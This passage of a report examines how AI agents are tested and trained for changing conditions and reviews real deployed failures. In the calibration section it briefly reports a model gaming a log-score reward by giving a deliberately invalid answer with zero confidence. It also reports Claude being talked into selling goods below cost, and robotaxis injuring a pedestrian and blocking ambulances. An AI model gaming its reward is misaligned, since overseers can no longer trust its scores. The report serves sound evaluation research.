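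Market prices are a cheaper benchmark than professional forecasters and are available for every date, but how AI compares with them varies between tests. All 12 models in Forecast-Dojo did worse than the market. On the 54 FABench questions with a matching market, six of eight agents scored within about three points of it, and the best three did slightly better than it. These results don't show that AI caught up with the market between spring and July, because FABench used different events as well as newer models, and 54 questions is a small sample.

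A third way to link months is to rerun an old model. Metaculus enters its own bots, which have used largely the same prompt since 2024. Its bot based on OpenAI's o3 came second in the second quarter of 2025 but finished outside the top 20 in spring 2026. The underlying model hadn't got worse, so the fall suggests that the competition had improved. But an old model's knowledge also becomes more out of date each month, even if a news search makes up for some of this.

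ForecastBench adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains, it estimates how hard each dataset question is from the scores of all the forecasters and then calculates

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

Suppose an agent scores 0.20 on questions with a difficulty of 0.25, and 0.12 on questions with a difficulty of 0.10. If the average difficulty is 0.175, the adjusted scores are 0.125 and 0.195, so the agent did better on the hard questions. The method needs some forecasters who answer questions from both months. If better agents replaced all the old ones at once, the new questions would look easier.

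Readers can also mistake a change of scale for progress. In March 2026, ForecastBench replaced its published adjusted score with 100 × (1 − √adjusted score), on which higher is better. Anyone comparing leaderboards from before and after the change has to convert the figures first.

### Events that somebody thought to ask about

An examiner has to think of an event before writing a live question about it, and the question then tells the agent what might happen. FutureEval's questions about Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's share listing, for example, concern familiar kinds of event. The agent has to judge how likely the event is, but doesn't have to notice that something outside its model of the world is possible. If the shop's owner asks how many deliveries will be late, the agent's answer won't show whether it would have thought of half-empty crates.

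Familiar events can still have unexpected outcomes, and agents forecast some of these badly. On about a quarter of FABench's questions, with or without research, the agents' average score was worse than if they had always said 50%. In one case, published forecasts all overestimated a film's opening weekend, and research led the agents to the same mistake. They tended to treat the few dissenting forecasts as remote possibilities.

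A test made mostly of ordinary events may even reward this habit. Metaculus prompts its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible advice for getting a high average score, but it would have misled the shop's agent in the month its supplier changed hauliers.

A replay of past events can include ones that nobody foresaw, because its designers know what happened. But asking about such an event gives away the surprise. In one set of questions written from later news reports, Paleka and colleagues found one about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask that unless someone had found a body there or the examiner had altered a real report to make a false version.

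FutureSim's open questions avoid part of this problem, because the agent has to list the possible answers itself and can leave some probability unassigned. The score is

1 − Σ (p − a)²,

where p is the probability that the agent gave to an outcome, and a is 1 for the actual outcome and 0 for any other. The sum includes the actual outcome even if the agent never listed it. If something unlisted happens, an agent that was certain of another answer scores −1, and one that gave it 60% and left the remaining 40% unassigned scores −0.36.

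## Training agents in environments that change

A program that generates changing tasks and checks the results can train agents as well as test them. Researchers have tried training agents with demonstrations of an agent adapting, rewards for accurate confidence, rewards for sound reasoning, and the outcomes of real events.

### How DynaWeave makes a fixed task change

DynaWeave, software by Yang and colleagues, adds outside events to existing tasks. It starts with a task, its simulated environment and its verifier. A language model then proposes events, which can be changes in what the user wants or in the environment, or outside news such as a typhoon warning for a traveller's destination. For each event, the model specifies the effect, the trigger and how much the agent will be told. Automatic checks and an independent review then remove events that can't run, aren't plausible or make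 no difference to the task.

Suppose the task is to book a meeting room for 15:30. The model might generate three events: another team books the room, that team cancels, and the user moves the meeting to 16:00. The team can't cancel before it has booked, so DynaWeave records that order in a graph. The user's message doesn't depend on the other two events, so it can come at any point. The graph can't contain loops, because if two events each had to come after the other, neither could happen.

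Each event has one of three triggers:

- The agent completes a particular action. For example, the other team takes the room just after the agent has checked that it is free.
- A simulated clock reaches a set time. Each tool call moves the clock forward by a fixed amount, so the speed of the computer doesn't affect the test.
- The event has a fixed chance of happening at each step. The designer fixes the random seed in advance so that the run is repeatable.

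The user's message about 16:00 is a loud event. Losing the room could be a silent event, or a partial one if a message says only that some bookings have changed.

The verifier changes only when an event happens. If the run ends before the user's message arrives, the verifier still requires a booking at 15:30. Yang and colleagues run the strict check with an old and an adapted solution, and also test that the revised verifier agrees with the original when all events are switched off.

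Yang and colleagues produced 2,095 scenarios with 3,414 events in 36 environments, including shops, banks and travel services. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, supplied one successful run for each scenario. They then trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters to produce the larger model's next action at each step of these runs, without any reward for adapting.

### Adaptation or basic tool use?

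Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on three benchmarks they had not used in training. The table shows results from before and after training for CostBench, where prices, tools and preferences change, and ToolMaze, where tools fail. All figures are percentages.

| Model size | CostBench tasks completed | ToolMaze tasks completed, no failures | ToolMaze tasks completed, with failures | ToolMaze recovery rate |
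|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 3.0 → 70.3 | 42.5 → 53.3 | 12.1 → 22.2 | 19.0 → 21.6 |
| 4 billion | 72.4 → 90.8 | 57.3 → 65.0 | 21.3 → 25.4 | 26.5 → 28.9 |
| 9 billion | 86.8 → 92.4 | 64.8 → 66.3 | 26.4 → 28.3 | 29.8 → 31.6 |

The most striking result, the smallest model's rise from 3.0% to 70.3% on CostBench, is weak evidence of adaptation. An agent can complete a CostBench task without finding the cheapest route, so it can ignore a price rise and still succeed. Even after training, this model only performed about as well as the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Its invalid tool calls fell from 19.8% to 0.2% of all its calls, which suggests that it mostly learned to use the tools properly. But invalid calls can't fully explain its low score before training, because GPT-4o made them just as often as it did then and completed 90% of the tasks.

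The ToolMaze results support the same reading. The smallest model gained about 11 percentage points when no tools failed and 10 when some did. After open, temporary failures, its success rate rose from 24.5% to 49.8%, but its recovery rate rose only from 46.7% to 48.8%. Even the largest trained model failed more than 70% of the tasks with tool failures. Its composite ToolMaze score of 32.28 was just above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 32.19, but Gemini also handles these failures poorly.

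On the Gaia2 tasks about adapting to events, the two smaller models scored zero both before and after training. The largest model rose from zero to 2.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.0%.

The missing control is a model trained on demonstrations of the same tasks without any events, which would show how much practice with tools alone contributes. A different experiment by Yang and colleagues provides some of this information. They trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,048 demonstrations each, leaving out a different source of change each time.

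| Training of the 4-billion model | CostBench | ToolMaze, no failures | ToolMaze, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 57.3 | 21.3 |
| All three sources of change | 87.1 | 61.8 | 24.1 |
| No changes in what the user wants | 50.4 | 61.3 | 22.3 |
| No changes in the environment | 82.7 | 61.0 | 19.1 |
| No outside news | 80.6 | 64.5 | 21.2 |

Training without changes in the environment made the model better at ToolMaze when no tools failed, but slightly worse than the untrained model when some did. The model trained on all three sources did about as well without failures and five points better with them. This is the best evidence that DynaWeave teaches some adaptation, though Yang and colleagues caution that the sets of demonstrations also differ in the tasks and environments they cover.

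Training without changes in the user's preferences lowered CostBench completion from the untrained model's 72.4% to 50.4%. Perhaps the model learned to persist with the original request, which is wrong when preferences change. Training on a narrow set of changes can therefore be worse than no training.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Imitation shows the model what to do but doesn't reward it for reporting doubt. Damani and colleagues' calibration reward does, by giving 1 for a correct answer and subtracting a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. They compared it with a version that used the log score, in a toy task where the model had to name an arm and state its confidence. With the log score, the model learned to name an invalid arm, −1, with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but 0% accuracy. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4%, and its confidence closely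 matched that.

The arithmetic explains the difference. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, its expected reward is p² with the Brier score, or about 0.12 at p = 34.4%. With the log score it is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under both rules, so it beats an honest attempt only under the log score. An honest attempt becomes worthwhile there once p exceeds about 65%.

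*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the Brier score's success to the fact that it is bounded, so no single answer can lose more than a fixed amount. That can't be the full explanation, because Tan and colleagues' double-weighted Brier penalty is also bounded, and it made their model less accurate.

These experiments don't show that a model stays calibrated when the world changes. A model could learn how often it is right about mathematics and still be overconfident about a supplier that has just changed hauliers. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists calibration on new cases that differ from old ones as a subject for future work.

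### Rewards for handling evidence well

Forecasts about real events concern a changing world, but rewards based on their outcomes are slow and noisy. An 80% forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so even when 80% is the correct probability, the forecast gets the larger penalty one time in five.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) rewards the research process instead. Its agent searches the web and reads pages. When the agent has finished a line of enquiry, it can "fold" its work into a summary with four parts: the current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, the search history, and what to look for next. The software then deletes the raw pages and the agent continues from the summary. New evidence and searches add to the old ones, but each new probability replaces the last,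 so the agent no longer sees its earlier forecasts and the summary is not a full record of failed predictions.

A second language model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment between folds without access to the outcome. It scores the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and summary on three criteria each, with 0 to 2 points per criterion. A segment with 24 of the 30 possible points earns a reward of 0.8. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, an impossible probability or a leaked outcome, lowers the reward to −1. The agent can earn full marks for leaving its forecast unchanged when the new evidence gives no reason to revise it, so constant revision doesn't earn extra reward.

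Chai and colleagues first taught Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, by imitation when to fold and how to write a summary. They then trained it on the grades with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 questions from Polymarket.

| Version of the model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
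| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with folding | not tested | 0.193 |
| Folding taught by imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Folding taught by imitation, then grades with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Folding taught by imitation, then grades with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Grades with PPO, no folding | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Grades with GRPO, no folding | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Market prices | not tested | 0.134 |

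The PPO version with folding beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205. But on Polymarket, most of the improvement over the untrained model came before the agent received any graded reward. The summaries alone lowered the score by 0.028, imitation lowered it by another 0.031, and PPO by another 0.015. With only 126 questions, the improvement from PPO could be due to chance. PPO improved the score more on ForecastBench, by 0.041.

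The apparent value of folding also depended on the algorithm. Without folding, PPO made the Polymarket forecasts worse than the untrained model's, while GRPO did about as well as it did with folding. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of folding, though, because the versions with folding had also learned from demonstrations.

Chai and colleagues argue for grading the process. They examined 150 research runs on 30 live questions, and runs with a detectable error in reasoning or evidence picked the right outcome about as often as runs without one. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the finding also raises a problem for their own approach, because if these errors don't make forecasts less accurate, it is unclear why removing them should help. The errors may have made the probabilities less accurate in ways that a count of right and wrong picks is too crude to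 detect.

### Learning from what actually happened

Other researchers train forecasters on real outcomes. FutureWorld, for example, is a live training environment that rewards agents once the outcomes of its questions are known. The main argument for this approach is that a well-written explanation can't affect a reward based on the outcome, but it might raise the score given by a language model that grades reasoning.

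Chai and colleagues prove that grading each segment gives the same average training signal as the final outcome, with less noise, if each grade equals the run's expected reward from that point. That condition is hard to meet. For example, if the grader gives higher grades to forecasts that cite many sources, and those forecasts are no better, training will push the agent towards citing sources however many questions it practises on. Noise in the outcomes, by contrast, averages out over enough questions, because the Brier score still favours true beliefs on average.

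Designers can also avoid the delay by replaying past events, whose outcomes are already known, if they keep the answers from leaking. Chai and colleagues' controls all use grades, so their results can't show that grades are a better signal than outcomes. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model on the same questions, once with grades and once with outcomes.

### What total reward hides

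An agent that keeps learning while it works may adapt to a new situation and lose its ability to handle the old one. Suppose three agents each run the shop through three periods, in which the supplier is reliable, then unreliable, then reliable again.

| Agent | Profit, reliable | Profit, unreliable | Profit, reliable again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | £100 | £40 | £100 | £240 |
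| Always keeps a large reserve | £80 | £80 | £80 | £240 |
| Adapts, then forgets | £100 | £100 | £40 | £240 |

All three agents have the same total but behave differently. *TSRL* (2026) measures forgetting as the change in performance on earlier tasks. That change is £40 − £100 = −£60 for the third agent and zero for the other two.

MORPHEUS, a simulated business from the company Skyfall AI, uses six measures to separate these differences: the reward in each set of conditions, the speed of adaptation, forgetting, recovery time, stability and the gap to the best possible reward. The simulation never resets, so a bad decision can affect everything that comes later. It inserts eleven kinds of failure, such as missing data, at rates from 5% to 30%, and it changes demand and failure rates at fixed times. These times don't depend on the training schedule, so an agent can't use the timing of its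 own updates to predict a change.

The reward in MORPHEUS combines failures, costs and output, and has a theoretical maximum of 0.5. The benchmark counts how many steps an agent takes to bring its average reward up to half that maximum. Skyfall AI trained Qwen3-14B on demonstrations from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then trained it further with four methods. In a task about allocating resources, a method that protects the parts of the network important for earlier work earned the most, but a method that estimates the hidden conditions adapted fastest. Ranking the methods by reward alone would have hidden that advantage. Plain PPO generally adapted in the first set of conditions but failed to adapt in later ones. All four methods fell far short of the maximum, which is an unrealistic target because it assumes no failures.

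Scores from the end of each period can still miss a temporary drop in performance. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on their earlier tasks at frequent intervals while they learned new ones. Performance on the earlier tasks dropped substantially after a new task began, then recovered partly or completely. If the shop's agent had such a drop while learning about a new supplier, it could run out of stock from the old one, and a test at the end of the month would show nothing wrong.

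*SEAGym* (2026) checks agents that rewrite their own supporting software by running each saved version on the same 80 training tasks. One system finished better than it started, but an intermediate version failed in a way that looked like forgetting, apparently because of the agent's changes to its own software.

Several studies had found that models forget less when trained by reward than by imitation, so some researchers hoped that training by reward would largely avoid forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that older test material may have hidden the problem, since the models had probably seen some of it before. Models trained by reward still forgot a great deal on newer, less familiar tasks that combine images and text.

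### How far the training carries over

An agent trained in changing environments may do better on the kinds of change it practised, on new kinds, or on changes that no designer generated. The evidence is strongest for the first of these and weakest for the last.

There is fairly good evidence that training helps agents handle familiar kinds of change. DynaWeave's training included changing user requests and resources that become unavailable, and CostBench includes both in a different environment. The drop to 50.4% when training left out changes in the user's wishes suggests that practice with such changes mattered.

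An agent can also benefit from practice without any change to its underlying model. In a maze game in *EvoEmpirBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes down a lesson after each attempt, replays the level with the lesson in its prompt, and keeps the lesson only if it completes the level with a higher score. Success rose from 45.6% to 64.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 73.3% to 78.9% for GPT-4.1. Each model played 90 games, so GPT-4.1's gain amounts to five games and could be due to chance. Most changes in these mazes come from the agent's own actions, such as breaking a wall, so the results provide little evidence about how well agents adapt to outside events.

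The evidence is mixed on whether training helps agents handle new kinds of change. Yang and colleagues think their training scenarios may not have included tools that return wrong answers without an error message. On temporary failures of this type in ToolMaze, training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 7.5% to 14.8% but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 9.0% to 8.5%. On permanent failures, the smaller model's rate rose from 6.8% to 11.5% and the larger model's barely changed. The model trained without changes in the environment did worse than an untrained one when tools failed.

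Only the forecasting results of Chai and colleagues involve real-world changes rather than generated ones. Training improved the agent's forecasts of events in late summer 2026. But someone had already chosen each question, so the agent never had to notice an unexpected development for itself, and it risked nothing by being wrong. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a 2026 review, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that act. None of the work it covers yet includes an agent that keeps revising a reusable world model without being told when its task has changed.

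None of these experiments directly rewards an agent for detecting that the world has changed. DynaWeave's verifier checks the finished task, and Damani and colleagues reward confidence in an answer. The graded forecasts come closest, because the grader checks whether a change in probability follows from the evidence, but it has no record of when the world changed.

Designers can also build change detection into the agent instead of teaching it. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) describes MORPHIN, which monitors rewards with the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. When the test signals a change, the agent goes back to exploring at random. In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN detected a rise in congestion and recovered quickly. The detector failed when traffic became lighter, although performance improved anyway. The designers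 had to set the detector's sensitivity by trial and error for each environment.

DynaWeave already has most of what an experiment on rewarding agents for detecting change would need, because its software records when each event happens. A designer could ask the agent at intervals for the probability that something relevant has changed, and score the answers against that record. The events would have to happen without the agent being told, and some runs should contain no events, so that the agent loses reward for false alarms. Testing the agent on a kind of event left out of training would show whether it had learned to notice change in general or only the kinds it had trained on.

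## What deployed systems did when their assumptions failed

Outside designed tests, nobody records when the world changes, so evidence about real failures comes from company filings, official documents and news reports written afterwards. These sources are detailed enough in four cases to establish what the system assumed, what changed and what harm resulted.

### A sepsis alert that overwhelmed hospital staff

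The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which hospital patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. Like any model based on past records, it depended on new patients resembling earlier ones. Its usefulness also depended on staff having time to respond.

In spring 2020, hospitals cancelled elective surgery because of COVID-19, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* reports that across 24 hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level. Staff complained, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020.

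The extra alerts weren't necessarily wrong. Sicker patients could account for the larger share who set off an alert, as the researchers explain in Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. The model may have been right about many of these patients and still given staff more work than they could handle.

The figures count only alerts, so they can't show whether the excess alerts or the pause harmed any patient. The pause may have removed little protection. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that another Michigan study found the model missed two thirds of sepsis patients, a finding Epic disputed.

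### A robotaxi that misread a collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her too. According to Cruise, its car accurately tracked the pedestrian and the other vehicle before they collided, but the software then classified the car's own collision with her as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop, so it moved forward about 20 feet with the woman beneath it and seriously injured her. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but a mapping error contributed to its attempt to do so.

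The car had evidence against its classification almost immediately, but as with the underwater robot, the evidence was useful only if the system could interpret it. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* quotes the engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned from the consultancy Exponent. About 0.23 seconds after the first contact, the left front wheel ran over the pedestrian and triggered the anti-lock brakes. The software registered a wheel fault but did not infer that a person was under the car.

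Cruise's staff did not know about the dragging in the first hours, but more than 100 employees knew by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, staff played or tried to play a video of it, but connection problems disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for this reason. Cruise then paused all its driving nationwide and recalled the software, and its chief executive left.

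Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic is also a hazard. In December 2022, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or got stuck in traffic, both of which can increase the risk of a crash. But moving a car that may have someone beneath it is a commitment, like signing the supplier's contract, and required far more certainty than the car could have had.

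The technical account has limits. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, notes that Cruise released Exponent's analysis with heavy redactions and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

### Freeway lanes that had closed

In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly treated closed freeway lanes as open. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's chronology. In Phoenix, one car drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 driving systems.

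Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone in the May events, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. These problems need different repairs, and the June update addressed each of them. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

The problem returned in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get around a rolling roadblock by the highway patrol. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the state banned Waymo's cars from its freeways from 11 November. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries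 or collisions, and it limited freeway driving in its other markets too. The harm so far has been lost service and danger to road workers. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the June repair was faulty or the November closures looked different from those it was built for.

A car can also detect a danger correctly and respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Waymo responded the same day by limiting where and when its cars could drive in conditions that made flooding likely. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes the opposite problem during a storm in November, when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic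 jams until Waymo paused the service.

### Cars that waited at dark traffic lights

The best evidence on the drawbacks of stopping comes from a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator that it is safe to proceed. They wait for the reply, so the procedure depends on getting one quickly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

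In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, the first lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

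Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car was recorded as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Some of the stops were caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights.

While the cars waited, they held up emergency services and public transport. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's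 hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

Most incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Stranded cars stay on the streets after new rides end, because each one still needs an operator or someone to move it.

Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, but the city documented at least four. The city acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and that its staff recorded few incidents because they were busy with the emergency.

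### Why a fallback for one car can fail for a fleet

A fallback is what a system does when it is uncertain. Waiting for a human operator is a good fallback for one self-driving car, because an operator is nearly always free. But a power cut makes many cars uncertain at once, so they all end up waiting for the same operators.

A simple model shows how sharply this matters. Let N be the number of cars, c the number of questions that the operators can answer per minute, and t the number of minutes that a car drives between questions. If every car that asks has to wait for an answer, the number of cars standing still settles at about

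N − c × t,

or near zero if this is negative. The product c × t is the number of cars that the operators can keep moving.

Suppose the operators can answer ten questions a minute and each car has a question every 20 minutes during a power cut, so the operators can keep 200 cars moving. A fleet of 200 would hardly be affected, but in a fleet of 800, about 600 cars would be standing still at any time, each for about an hour. Either doubling the number of operators or halving the number of questions would still leave 400 cars waiting. These figures are invented, but they show how a procedure that worked for a small fleet can fail when the fleet grows faster than its support. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles.

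Since the power cut, Waymo has added an internal alert that triggers when cars' questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, which serves as a change detector for the whole fleet. Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. To limit the consequences for others, California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and let local officials order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, Automotive Fleet reports.

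Marking a blackout won't help when the cars stop for another reason. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In Wuhan, China, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026, and AP reports that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) attributes the safety stops to a suspected system failure and mentions minor collisions. Police reported no injuries. The fault was apparently in the system that the cars shared, so they would have stopped together even if the roads had been entirely normal.

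### What public failures leave out

These cases prove that the failures happen and that they can injure people or delay an ambulance, but they can't show how often. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. The company hasn't said how many of those crossings involved a long wait, or how many two-minute stops the same cars make on a normal Saturday, so nobody outside Waymo can work out how many the power cut added.

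The cases also can't show what another design would have done. Cars that never asked for confirmation would have kept traffic moving on 20 December, but some might have entered a junction at the wrong moment. Ten days earlier, Waymo had filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Making the cars bolder or more cautious overall would have reduced one problem and probably worsened the other.

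Failures that are easy to see are more likely to enter the public record. Anyone can film a robotaxi blocking a street, but when software misses a case of sepsis, the patient looks like any other who got worse. A system that notices a change and copes with it rarely makes the news. Companies also control much of the evidence. Waymo at first claimed that its figures on stops were confidential, then voluntarily released a few, and the city still doesn't know where the stops were or how long they lasted.

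In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic voluntarily reported one of its own failures. A modified version of its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, lost money, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Such candour is useful, but a firm is more likely to publish a failure that embarrassed it than one that injured someone.

### Tests that could have revealed the failures

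Each system could have passed a reasonable-looking test before its failure.

| Failure | A test the system could pass | A test that could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Too many sepsis alerts | Accuracy on past patients | Past records with most elective patients removed, counting alerts per nurse |
| Cruise's pull-over | Ordinary side collisions | A person who disappears beneath the car, with wheel readings that contradict a side impact |
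| Entering closed lanes | Familiar arrangements of signs and cones | New arrangements, with another hazard that makes the closed lane look safer |
| Waiting at dark lights | One car at one junction | Hundreds of cars that share a few operators, while emergency services also call for help |

The right-hand column is easy to write in hindsight. Before a failure, a designer can list what each fallback relies on, such as a free operator, a correct map or a working data connection, and test what happens when every vehicle loses it at once. This would have led to the blackout test without anyone predicting a power cut.

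As with the shop's contracts, the score has to penalise too much caution as well as too little. For cars, it has to count the minutes they block a road, and especially the minutes they delay an ambulance, as well as collisions.

A repair needs its own test. For freeway closures, testers could try the new software on arrangements of cones and signs that the engineers did not see while writing it.

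Tests should also cover the operators and hotlines that the cars depend on. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city. Waymo's hotline was a known weak point before the power cut. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.
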